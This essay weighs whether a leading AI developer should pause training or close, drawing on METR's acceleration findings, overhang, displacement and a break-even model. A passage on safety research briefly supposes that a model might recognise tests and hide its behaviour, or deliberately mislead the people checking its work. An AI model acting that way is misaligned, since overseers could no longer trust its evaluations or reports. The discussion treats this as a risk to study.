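The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main measure of progress is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of earlier progress in one year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

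METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

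METR gave reasons why the doubling might be an overestimate. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. But the figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Readers can't weigh these points because Anthropic redacted evidence, though METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have shown whether the figure is right.

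The causes are even less certain than the speed. METR's estimate that AI's share is 80% is tentative. It covers only the current acceleration, because the group thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is under half. As AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and some of the extra speed then comes from the chips. This is compatible with METR's finding about computing, because that finding concerned training runs.

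In Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour while computing stays fixed makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. For AI assistance alone to double the pace, it would have to multiply labour by about 3.5. If Tadepalli is right, limiting the chips available for experiments would slow a developer more than METR's 80% suggests, and postponing a training run while the experiments continue would leave most of what drives its progress in place.

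Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reported. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff do. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, Greenblatt's formula would give only about a fourfold speed-up with computing power held fixed. People may also misjudge their own speed. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains.

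Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took a less subjective approach, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but only if a line of code was worth as much as before. That condition is doubtful because AI can easily write long-winded code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

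Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. In February METR (2026) reported that a growing number of developers had declined to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. In a separate test, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reported that the agents made only small contributions. That fits METR's report from Anthropic, where people still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

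A rough doubling at Anthropic is therefore credible for well-specified tasks, but a speed-up of ten times or more isn't. How a doubling changes the value of a pause depends on Anthropic's rivals. If they have doubled their pace too, a gap that once took them three months to close now takes six weeks, and the longest useful pause has halved. If only Anthropic has sped up, its lead is growing and it can pause for longer before they catch up. METR studied one company, so we can't tell from its report which of these is happening.

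### Overhang

Part of the delay from a pause may disappear after the pause ends. Suppose half of a developer's normal progress comes from more and better chips, and half from research. It stops all work for 12 months while its suppliers keep delivering chips. When it restarts, it is 12 months behind its old schedule but has a year's worth of new chips waiting. Over the next three months, those chips let it recover six months of progress, on top of the three months it would ordinarily make. It is then six months behind its old schedule instead of 12.

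The pause in this example still delays dangerous AI, but people get less warning of each new capability during the catch-up. With the same shares, the 42-day delay in the earlier case of a three-month lead would shrink to 21 days.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limiting the computing power used for training would cause rapid progress later only if the limit either ends suddenly or is evaded, and developers can then get most of the way back to where they would have been. Companies order chips and build data centres long in advance, which makes a large overhang more likely. So does any research that continues during the pause. Researchers who are short of chips may also look harder for efficient methods, which remain useful when chips are plentiful again.

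The case against a large overhang is that developers can't make up all the delayed progress at once. In the training-speed task that METR gave to AI models, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. If a halt stops this kind of search, developers will still have to work through the failed ideas afterward. Companies that expected a long halt would probably also order fewer chips. Governments could avoid a sudden jump in progress by lifting a limit gradually. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, suggests caps that rise over time or taxes at a variable rate.

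Overhang probably cancels the largest share of the delay from a pause like Anthropic's, because research and chip deliveries continue almost unchanged. A long halt that also stopped experiments would lose a smaller share of its delay, but it could still end with a larger absolute jump in capabilities because there would be more to catch up on.

### Turning time into safety

A delay makes people safer only if someone uses it to reduce the danger, and its length can be a poor measure of how much useful work gets done. Suppose 200 people at a company already work on safety and 100 more join them for six weeks, adding 600 person-weeks of work. Delaying the frontier by two and a half days gives the original 200 only about 70 extra person-weeks before dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees may therefore help much more than its pretraining delay, even if the newcomers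 are slower at first. But a company could move staff without postponing anything, so the transfer counts as a benefit of the pause only if the pause made those people available.

Anthropic has reported one concrete result, which is that it found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The number doesn't show how serious they were, or how many an attacker could have used. Still, a company can do this work before its next model exists, and its systems stay harder to break into whatever rivals do.

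Other problems may appear only in more capable models. If a future model can recognise a test and hide what it would do elsewhere, researchers may learn little about that behaviour by studying a weaker model that can't. Delaying pretraining gives researchers more time with the old models, while a waiting period gives them time with the new one before it starts helping to build its successor. If the serious problems are new in each generation, researchers could learn more from two weeks with the new model than from six more weeks with the old ones, but if today's models already have those problems, the longer delay is better.

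The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Felipecalerof argues that pausing too early stops development when safety work isn't especially productive, and may not lengthen the critical period later, or may even shorten it. Overhang is one way that could happen. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

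METR's findings weaken the argument that it is too early to pause. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, according to METR, the company's public report understated the acceleration of AI development. An early warning doesn't prove danger, but if even the developer may have missed one, it is risky to wait for the ideal moment to pause.

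People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei expects a great deal from a coordinated slowdown of a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers aren't a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Neither estimate rests on a measured rate, since researchers have indexes of capability but no accepted index of safety progress. A few days or weeks hardly matter by themselves on Lifland's view, while six weeks would be a noticeable part of the time Amodei thinks is needed, but only if the whole frontier slowed by that much.

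AI could also speed up safety research, in which case holding back a new model would delay some of that research. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous". Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of the problem by exempting safety research, which gets a 14-day head start with each model, provided that researchers can trust the results. They know a model least in those first two weeks, when it might do the work badly or deliberately mislead the people checking it.

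## Should a careful developer stop if less careful ones carry on?

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that it matters a great deal to everyone else which company builds the first dangerous system. A calculation of delay does not account for this. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it gave the world more time to prepare, but could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. They thought a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

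### What the careful developer would give up

A leading developer decides how thoroughly to test a model before using it to build the next one. If a careful leader stops, a rival makes that decision. Amodei worries partly about countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". American companies and policymakers also fear that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This fear is a weak argument against one American company pausing for six weeks, because its American rivals would still be ahead of China, but a much stronger one against a long halt by all American developers.

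A careful developer that stopped would also lose some influence over the others. Amodei calls his strategy for using that influence a "Race to the Top". He says many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A company that had stopped building new models would have fewer jobs to offer and eventually less to sell, so it would lose much of this influence.

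The evidence for this is Amodei's own recollection, and candidates may name a practice partly because they know Anthropic likes to hear it. The mechanism probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. Publishing a safety policy takes little effort, while giving up six weeks of training could set a rival back considerably.

Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, so his argument supports staying near the front more than it supports leading. A developer could give up several weeks of its lead and keep most of its influence, as long as job candidates and customers still wanted it.

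If a careful developer pauses, defenders might also have to do without its next models. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. If a less careful developer releases a model that is better at attacking software, defenders will want one at least as good. But a pause in training doesn't take away Mythos Preview or any other finished model. Anthropic also reports that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them, so for now faster repairs might help defenders more than a better model would.

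Safety research may suffer more if a careful developer stops. In April, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Even so, a developer whose agents fell a generation or two behind might do safety research more slowly than a rival that had kept going.

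### Objections from 2023

Some of the arguments against pausing date from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. The 2023 debate was about a general pause, so only some of the arguments apply to a single developer.

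Opponents argued that a pause would make safety research worse because researchers need to test their ideas on real systems, and a pause would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models. Before GPT-3, the opponents said, researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, and much of their theory turned out to be irrelevant or misleading. If only one developer pauses, other companies keep producing models that researchers can study, although outsiders rarely get full access to them.

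The opponents also expected a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, developers would come out of a ten-year pause with chips suddenly 16 times as good for the money. Little of this unused improvement builds up when only one company pauses, because its rivals use the better chips as they arrive. The paused company may catch up quickly afterwards, but this doesn't cause a sudden advance in the most capable AI.

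Of the objections to a pause, displacement applies best to a single company pausing. Opponents predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to countries without a pause or work remotely for employers there. Researchers leaving a single paused company wouldn't have to do either, because its American rivals are hiring. If those least worried about the risks left first, the rivals would gain their skills without becoming more careful.

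Another fear about a worldwide ban was that any government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. This fear doesn't apply to a company that stops by choice.

Supporters of a pause replied that the opponents were attacking something nobody had proposed. They wanted a stopgap while governments built lasting international limits on dangerous models, citing the limits on nuclear weapons and the ban on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. The opponents answered that if too few countries joined, the stopgap would be a pause by only some countries. Others disputed the opponents' view that alignment was going well, arguing that training a model to behave pleasantly doesn't show that it has good goals.

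The two camps were closer on lone pauses than one might expect. At least one advocate of international limits agreed that a single company's halt would not be credible without assurances, would probably do little about the race and would favour the least responsible developers. The halts of 2026 have hardly tested these predictions, because they lasted days or weeks and most of the predicted effects would take months or years to appear.

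### Why stop anyway?

A developer that stops no longer puts competitive pressure on its rivals, and they can't learn from models it hasn't built. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing American companies in general, because Chinese companies would then have less capable models to train their own on, and worse algorithms and models to steal. A pause by one company would have a smaller effect, because trailing companies could still learn from the other American leaders. The effect would be larger if the company were far ahead of those leaders, but it would then also have more to lose by stopping.

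Supporters of a lone pause also doubt that it matters so much who leads. If advanced AI is easy to control, any leader will probably manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If it is so hard to control that nobody can learn how in time, a careful leader will fail too. A careful leader makes a difference only if the difficulty is somewhere in between. This is a good argument about accidents, but it leaves out deliberate misuse. A government or company could control its AI perfectly and use it to dominate everyone else, which is presumably part of what worries Amodei about authoritarian states.

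This year's break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models don't show which developer is safer. Incident counts are a poor guide anyway, because a company that looks harder will find and report more incidents.

### A pause as an alarm

The most ambitious argument for pausing alone is that it would change what others do. In one proposal, Anthropic would stop developing capabilities for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the halt and ask the other labs to join. Supporters think this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs have said roughly that they would stop if the others did. Supporters also point out that after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. This shows that withholding a model can get officials' attention, though Mythos's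 hacking ability must have contributed.

In the April 2026 short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, Anthropic stops training new models with no date for resuming, and analysts guess that it has lost $150 billion to $250 billion of its value. Within days, more members of Congress back a halt to data-centre construction, five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses deep concern. The story isn't evidence about what would really happen, but it clearly states the signalling argument that outsiders would find it much harder to dismiss a warning as publicity if the company had given up most of its value to make it.

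How strongly a pause suggests that a company is truly alarmed by its models depends on how likely an insincere company would be to pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see a 30% chance that a company is alarmed, and that an alarmed company would pause half the time. If pausing costs $200 billion, a company that only wants publicity might pause 5% of the time, and seeing a pause should raise the officials' estimate from 30% to 81%. If pausing is cheap, a company that only wants publicity might pause 40% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 35%.

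Judging by the company's share price, Anthropic's November delay looked more like the cheap kind. The shares rose sharply on the day of Amodei's essay, less than two weeks after Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, the Associated Press reported. The delay may still cost the company sales.

The June document had a similar problem abroad. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days earlier. The Chinese article also described the document as a call for the world's major labs to slow down or pause. Anthropic had said that the world should have the option to pause, and that it would take part only if others did. The article's readers therefore got a stronger message than Anthropic had sent, along with a reason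 to distrust it.

Several people who replied to the story thought that a sacrifice wouldn't be enough without evidence. One argued that a pause has failed if everyone is left wondering why it happened. The commenter recalled how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, saying vaguely that he hadn't been consistently candid. The board never produced anything that convinced people, and he was back within days. Unlike the board, an AI developer that published its evidence might show others how to build the dangerous system.

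Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, sketched a pause that he found more believable. In his scenario, Anthropic's best model is close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, has coherent goals that its developers didn't intend, and can no longer be monitored reliably. Anthropic has a two-month lead and spends the first weeks trying to fix the model, until 40% of the company is working on the problem. When the fixes fail, it has outside evaluators review the evidence and shows its rivals that their newest models have the same fault. Amodei waits until then to ask Congress to make every company pause, and he brings a draft policy. In this version, people are persuaded mostly by the evidence, and the pause mainly shows that Anthropic believes it.

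Kwa also thought that in the original story Anthropic's safety research would basically collapse, because it could no longer afford the computing power. The story's author replied that research on existing models might cost much less than big training runs, but guessed that the money would last 6 to 12 months at most. The author also conceded that the governments' joint statement came implausibly fast, and put the chance of adequate legislation below 50% even with a significant global effort to pass it.

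A company may get only one chance to raise the alarm by stopping. If it stopped over a vague worry and restarted without having solved anything, people would take its next warning less seriously, so some would rather it wait until more researchers at rival labs are worried. Some of those researchers already are. Axios quoted OpenAI's Leo Gao comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and calling for a coordinated slowdown. But the same article reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to the AI narrative, so officials would have strong reasons to keep the boom going even if they believed the alarm.

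OpenAI's public position shows little sign that Anthropic's delay changed its mind. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This was five weeks after investors learned of the delay, and on the same day as Amodei's essay. They also proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, so OpenAI may be more willing to adopt common rules than to stop.

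### A break-even calculation

In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on the argument against pausing alone. If a careful developer has about an 80% chance of getting things right, and anyone else in the race has only about 60%, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The 80% is in line with the 15–25% chance of catastrophe that Dearnaley says Amodei has repeatedly given. The 60% is illustrative, but the size of the gap matters more than either number.

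His comparison leaves out what else a pause might do. Let q be the chance that the pause hands the lead to a less careful rival at the moment when leading matters, and t the gain from extra time, in percentage points. Let w be the chance that the pause brings about a wider slowdown, and S the chance of a good outcome, in per cent, if it does. Suppose for now that the careful developer would certainly lead if it didn't pause, and that no wider slowdown would happen otherwise. Its pause then improves the odds if

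(1 − w)(80 − 20q + t) + wS > 80

Write n for 20q − t, the net loss when nobody else slows down. If S is above 80 and n is positive, the pause breaks even when

w = n / (S − 80 + n)

If n is zero or negative, the pause needs no help from anyone else.

q can be estimated from the length of the careful developer's lead. If that lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 days, a complete six-week stop has a 47% chance (42/90) of handing it over. The stop delays the first dangerous system by about 32 days on average, rather than the full 42, because the delay can't exceed the lead.

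The value of that time is much more speculative. One safety researcher has guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run year of safety work would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%. If a year-long slowdown across the frontier also halved the 20% risk in Dearnaley's example, S would rise from 80 to 90. Spread evenly over the year, that gain is about 0.03 points per day, or 0.9 points over 32 days.

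| Case | Careful developer's advantage | Chance of handing over the lead | Gain from time | Chance of a wider slowdown needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead certainly lost | 20 points | 100% | None | 67% |
| Complete six-week stop | 20 points | 47% | 0.9 points | 46% |
| Complete six-week stop | 5 points | 47% | 0.9 points | 13% |
| Complete six-week stop | 1 point | 47% | 0.9 points | None needed |
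| Delay of 2.5 days | 20 points | 3% | 0.07 points | 5% |

The last row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how far Anthropic's pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities. Such a short delay gains almost no time, but it also risks little of the lead, so even a small chance of persuading others to slow down would justify it. A complete stop by a developer that is really 20 points safer would need a nearly even chance of starting a wider slowdown to be justified.

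The careful developer may not be ahead. If it has only a 50% chance of leading, the expected loss from stopping is halved, and a wider slowdown has more room to reduce risk. The complete stop then breaks even at 17% instead of 46%. Public scores can't show which company is ahead, and this uncertainty makes pausing alone look considerably better than it does in Dearnaley's comparison.

A developer that continues might also bring about a wider slowdown, because it keeps its influence over governments and rivals. If continuing has a 10% chance of doing this, a complete stop needs a 51% chance of causing a wider slowdown, instead of 46%, to be the safer choice. This is the strongest reply to the signalling argument, though nobody has shown that a leading company's influence makes a slowdown more likely.

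Of these inputs, only the lead is backed by much measurement, and the value of extra time is little more than a guess. First place changes hands often, so a company that falls behind for a few weeks can often recover. The table is based on the assumption that a lost lead is never regained, so q would be smaller for a pause well before the dangerous point. Recovering may become harder if AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

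A few precedents bear on whether one developer's halt would lead others to slow down, but no one has measured how often that happens. Other companies followed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy within months, by Amodei's account, but copying a policy is a much smaller step than stopping. The 2023 letter produced no pause. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly attributed this year's halts to their own failures or to higher safety standards, not to a rival's restraint. Given this record, a 5% chance that a well-explained halt leads to a wider slowdown seems reasonable, but nearly 50% seems too high.

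The answer depends most on the careful developer's advantage over its rivals, which nobody has measured. The advantage is smaller if rivals are more careful than the developer thinks, or if the problem is so hard that care doesn't help. Dearnaley's figures would fit a world where whoever leads would succeed in 60% of cases and fail in 20%, and the outcome depends on the leader's care in the remaining 20%. If nobody can build advanced AI safely, the advantage is zero, which is consistent with Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could.

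Another commenter on the post expects that Amodei puts the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. If the rivals' risk stayed at 60%, Anthropic's advantage would be about 59 points, and a lone pause would look much worse. But developers have an obvious bias when they estimate their own advantage. As Lawfare points out, each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If five companies each credit themselves with a 20-point advantage over all the others, none will pause, although at most one can be right.

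## What would happen if a leading AI developer closed for good?

A developer that closes for good gives up its staff, chips and models, and has only limited control over who gets them. If it only paused, it would keep them and could start again if nobody followed its example.

In the simple race described earlier, closing gains no more time than a long pause, because neither can delay dangerous AI by more than the company's lead. But closing also frees people and chips for rivals to use. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous capability in T days, its nearest rival is L days behind, and the closure makes that rival k times as fast. The rival then gets there after (T + L)/k days, so

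delay = (T + L)/k − T

If T is greater than L/(k − 1), the delay is negative, which means that closing brings dangerous AI forward.

Greenblatt's rule of thumb for research speed gives a rough estimate of k. A rival as big as the leader that took over all its researchers and chips would work twice as fast. With a 90-day lead, closing would gain time only if the danger was less than 90 days away. If the rival took over half of the researchers and chips, the limit would be 180 days, and with a tenth it would be 900. Closing is probably better than these figures suggest, since new staff take time to become useful and rivals would no longer have the leader's new models to learn from. Even so, a company that closes years before the danger gains time only if most of its researchers and chips don't go to rivals.

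### What has to go somewhere

Researchers would be the hardest resource to keep from competitors. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a closing company could only persuade or pay its staff not to join one. The risk would rise if they went to a less careful company and probably fall if they moved to government or independent safety work.

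Other companies would use the closed developer's chips, whatever its researchers did. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which would rent it to another customer, most likely another AI developer. That would raise the risk, especially if Tadepalli is right that chips explain much of the recent acceleration. A closing company could keep paying for its chips and use them for safety research, but only until its money ran out.

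Model weights are the one major asset that a company can destroy. To do so, it would have to find and delete every copy, including any held by cloud companies that sell access to its models. Deletion rules out later theft and misuse, but it takes the models away from people who use them to find and repair security flaws. Keeping the weights in sealed storage and giving a few researchers access would preserve some of that benefit but leave some risk of theft. Selling the weights would be the riskiest option, because the buyer could remove the safeguards.

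Customers would take their money to rivals. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, its customers would have about $67 billion a year to spend elsewhere. Rivals could use that money to buy more chips and hire more people, which would raise the risk unless the customers chose a more careful developer or did without.

A developer that closes would need to sort through its unpublished methods before releasing any of them. Publishing a good safety technique lowers the risk because other developers can use it, but publishing a cheaper way to train models would speed up AI development everywhere. The company can destroy its documents, but the people who wrote them will remember the main ideas. Trade-secret law forbids them to use the details elsewhere, although a company that no longer exists is unlikely to be able to enforce it.

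The closed developer's safety teams could do more good at a rival than they did there, if the rival had been neglecting safety work and listened to them. They could also form an independent institute. If the teams split up, their members would lose their colleagues, computing power and access to unreleased models, and the risk would probably rise.

How much of this the company can arrange depends on how it closes.

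| What must go somewhere | Orderly closure | Insolvency | Sale of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Stay away on pay, or do safety work | Join whoever is hiring, often before the end | Mostly join the buyer |
| Computing contracts | Pay for safety research until they expire | Go to new tenants | Go to the buyer |
| Weights | Company deletes or seals them | Creditors may want them sold | Go to the buyer |
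| Customers | Get time to move, mostly to rivals | Move in a hurry, mostly to rivals | Mostly stay |
| Unpublished methods | Company publishes safety work and destroys the rest | Go to a bidder or leave with staff | Go to the buyer |
| Safety teams | Can form an institute with company money | Scatter | Depend on the buyer |

An orderly closure looks safest, but it's expensive. In an insolvency, the people in charge have to raise money for creditors, and the model weights and methods may be the most valuable assets left. The highest bidder might be the least careful one, though the government could block some buyers. A sale of the whole company doesn't stop its work. Whether risk rises or falls then depends on how careful the buyer is compared with the seller, and the sale also leaves one fewer competitor.

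OpenAI has an unusual check on the last two routes. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General requires its nonprofit parent to approve any liquidation or sale of material assets, and to give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. These rules could stop a careless sale, but they can't keep employees from leaving.

### The argument for closing

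A shutdown could still be worthwhile if it persuaded others to slow down. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, MichaelDickens (2026) argues that any one of the leading companies should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe. He expects this would make governments take the danger more seriously. He also hopes it would show developers who blame competition for their speed that coordination might be possible. He admits that a shutdown probably wouldn't lead to sane regulation or a joint slowdown, but he thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

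His first answer is that the research that would be lost isn't doing much to prevent an AI takeover. This claim is hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of how much safety research reduces the risk. His second answer is that the company could instead stop developing more capable AI and spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out. Its researchers could work on problems that don't need the newest models, study existing models, or make deals with other companies for access to their latest models.

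The second plan seems clearly better than immediate closure. It would keep researchers and chips out of the race for longer and give the company time to arrange an orderly end. Its weak point is that it needs access to rivals' models, and a rival might not want to help a company that had just called its product a threat to humanity. Developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though so far only with limited access.

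MichaelDickens believes Anthropic could legally shut itself down because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. He is less sure about OpenAI. He considers fear of investors a terrible excuse for risking everyone's lives. He may be right morally, but investors could still obstruct a closure. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a formal dissolution usually requires a shareholder vote. Directors don't need such a vote to stop training models, so they could end the dangerous work first and settle what happens to the company later.

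One reply to the post suggested that companies should secure the option to shut down before selling shares to the public. It is too late for Anthropic to do so, because it sold its shares in November. OpenAI may still have time, as it is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring.

### Who would be left?

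The developer most likely to close over safety is the one that worries most about it. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful one builds it first and 40% if either of the others does. The average risk is about 33%. If the careful developer closes, the risk rises to 40%, even though neither of the others has become more reckless. The AI workforce can also become less cautious on average, if the most worried employees leave the field and the rest find new jobs in it.

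If one of the less careful developers closed instead, the average would fall to 30%, so it matters a lot which company follows MichaelDickens's advice. One commenter under *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagined running an unscrupulous rival the day after the closure. He would tell investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a new technique for building it safely. Another commenter expected the gap in the market to attract a dozen new frontier companies.

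Supporters reply that one fewer competitor means less pressure to hurry, and that skilled researchers are scarce. One commenter thought most of the benefit would come from Anthropic's researchers refusing to work on capabilities, and expected that alone to slow progress meaningfully. New companies would also need years of expertise and enormous computing power, which they couldn't easily get unless the closed company's staff and chips were available. These arguments therefore depend heavily on the researchers not doing capabilities work elsewhere.

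Some people would want the company to close even if that raised the risk. They think it is wrong to build something that may kill everyone, even if someone else would build it anyway, just as it is wrong to murder a man because someone else is about to. Their opponents answer that refusing to commit a murder usually leaves the victim alive, but if a company refuses to build dangerous AI, somebody else may build it instead. Better estimates of displacement wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about ethics.

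The closure could also fail as a warning. Several people thought the public would see it as an excuse from a company that couldn't win the race. As with a pause, officials learn little from a closure if a company that wasn't alarmed would have been just as likely to close, and a failing company might well close anyway. The warning is therefore more believable if the company closes while it is doing well, but that is also when its shareholders have the most to lose.

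Others worried about the government. One expected the United States to demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds and hand them to whoever had the best political connections. Another put the chance of this at very roughly even, and doubted that officials could assemble a team as good as those at the leading companies. A government would need such a team to build a better model, but it would need much less expertise to run the weights it had seized.

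Several people proposed alternatives to closure. Anthropic could stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones it has, or make its current generation the last to go through pretraining. It would keep its income for a while, because customers would leave gradually as better models appeared elsewhere. The company would have to decide what to do with its remaining money and staff before those customers were gone.

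MichaelDickens thinks there is a minimal chance that any company will shut down under present circumstances. He asks those who favour shutting down later what conditions would require it, how anyone would know those conditions had been met, and whether the company would keep its word. Amodei's condition for closing Anthropic is the belief that nobody can build AI safely. Outsiders couldn't tell when the company had reached that belief, because it isn't a measurement.

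### OpenAI's five days in November

One sceptic in the same discussion said, not quite accurately, that the experiment had already failed when OpenAI's board tried to shut the company down and Microsoft began hiring its staff. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, without announcing any plan to close OpenAI. According to CBS News, Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that the dismissal had no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

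OpenAI's board and executives discussed the possible end of the company in a meeting. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the meeting, described it under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

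Toner's answer has some logic, because a nonprofit whose mission is to benefit humanity doesn't have to preserve a company that endangers that mission. But Toner was only one director, and the account of her remark comes from a colleague who had changed sides and was recalling it nearly two years later. The full board may not have shared her view, and she may have meant only that the mission mattered more than the company.

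On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, though Microsoft hadn't publicly confirmed this. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them.

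Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors and thought dismissing Altman was appropriate. He then signed the letter supporting Altman's return because, he later testified, he was trying to save the company from destruction. Altman was back within the week and most of the directors left. Sutskever now says the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

Within one weekend, at least 90% of OpenAI's staff had somewhere else to go. Microsoft was an unusually good destination because it already supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to much of its technology. If the staff had moved, their work might have continued with little interruption, and OpenAI's board would have lost whatever control it had over the work.

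That makes the episode a strong warning to a board that wants to close a company against the wishes of its chief executive and staff, but weaker evidence about a closure they support. Many signatories wanted Altman back and stood to lose the value of their shares if OpenAI collapsed. Threatening to leave was the best way to bring him back and protect their shares, and they didn't have to follow through. If Altman himself had told them that their work was too dangerous to continue, and had shown them why, some would presumably have stopped.

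### When companies leave a product to others

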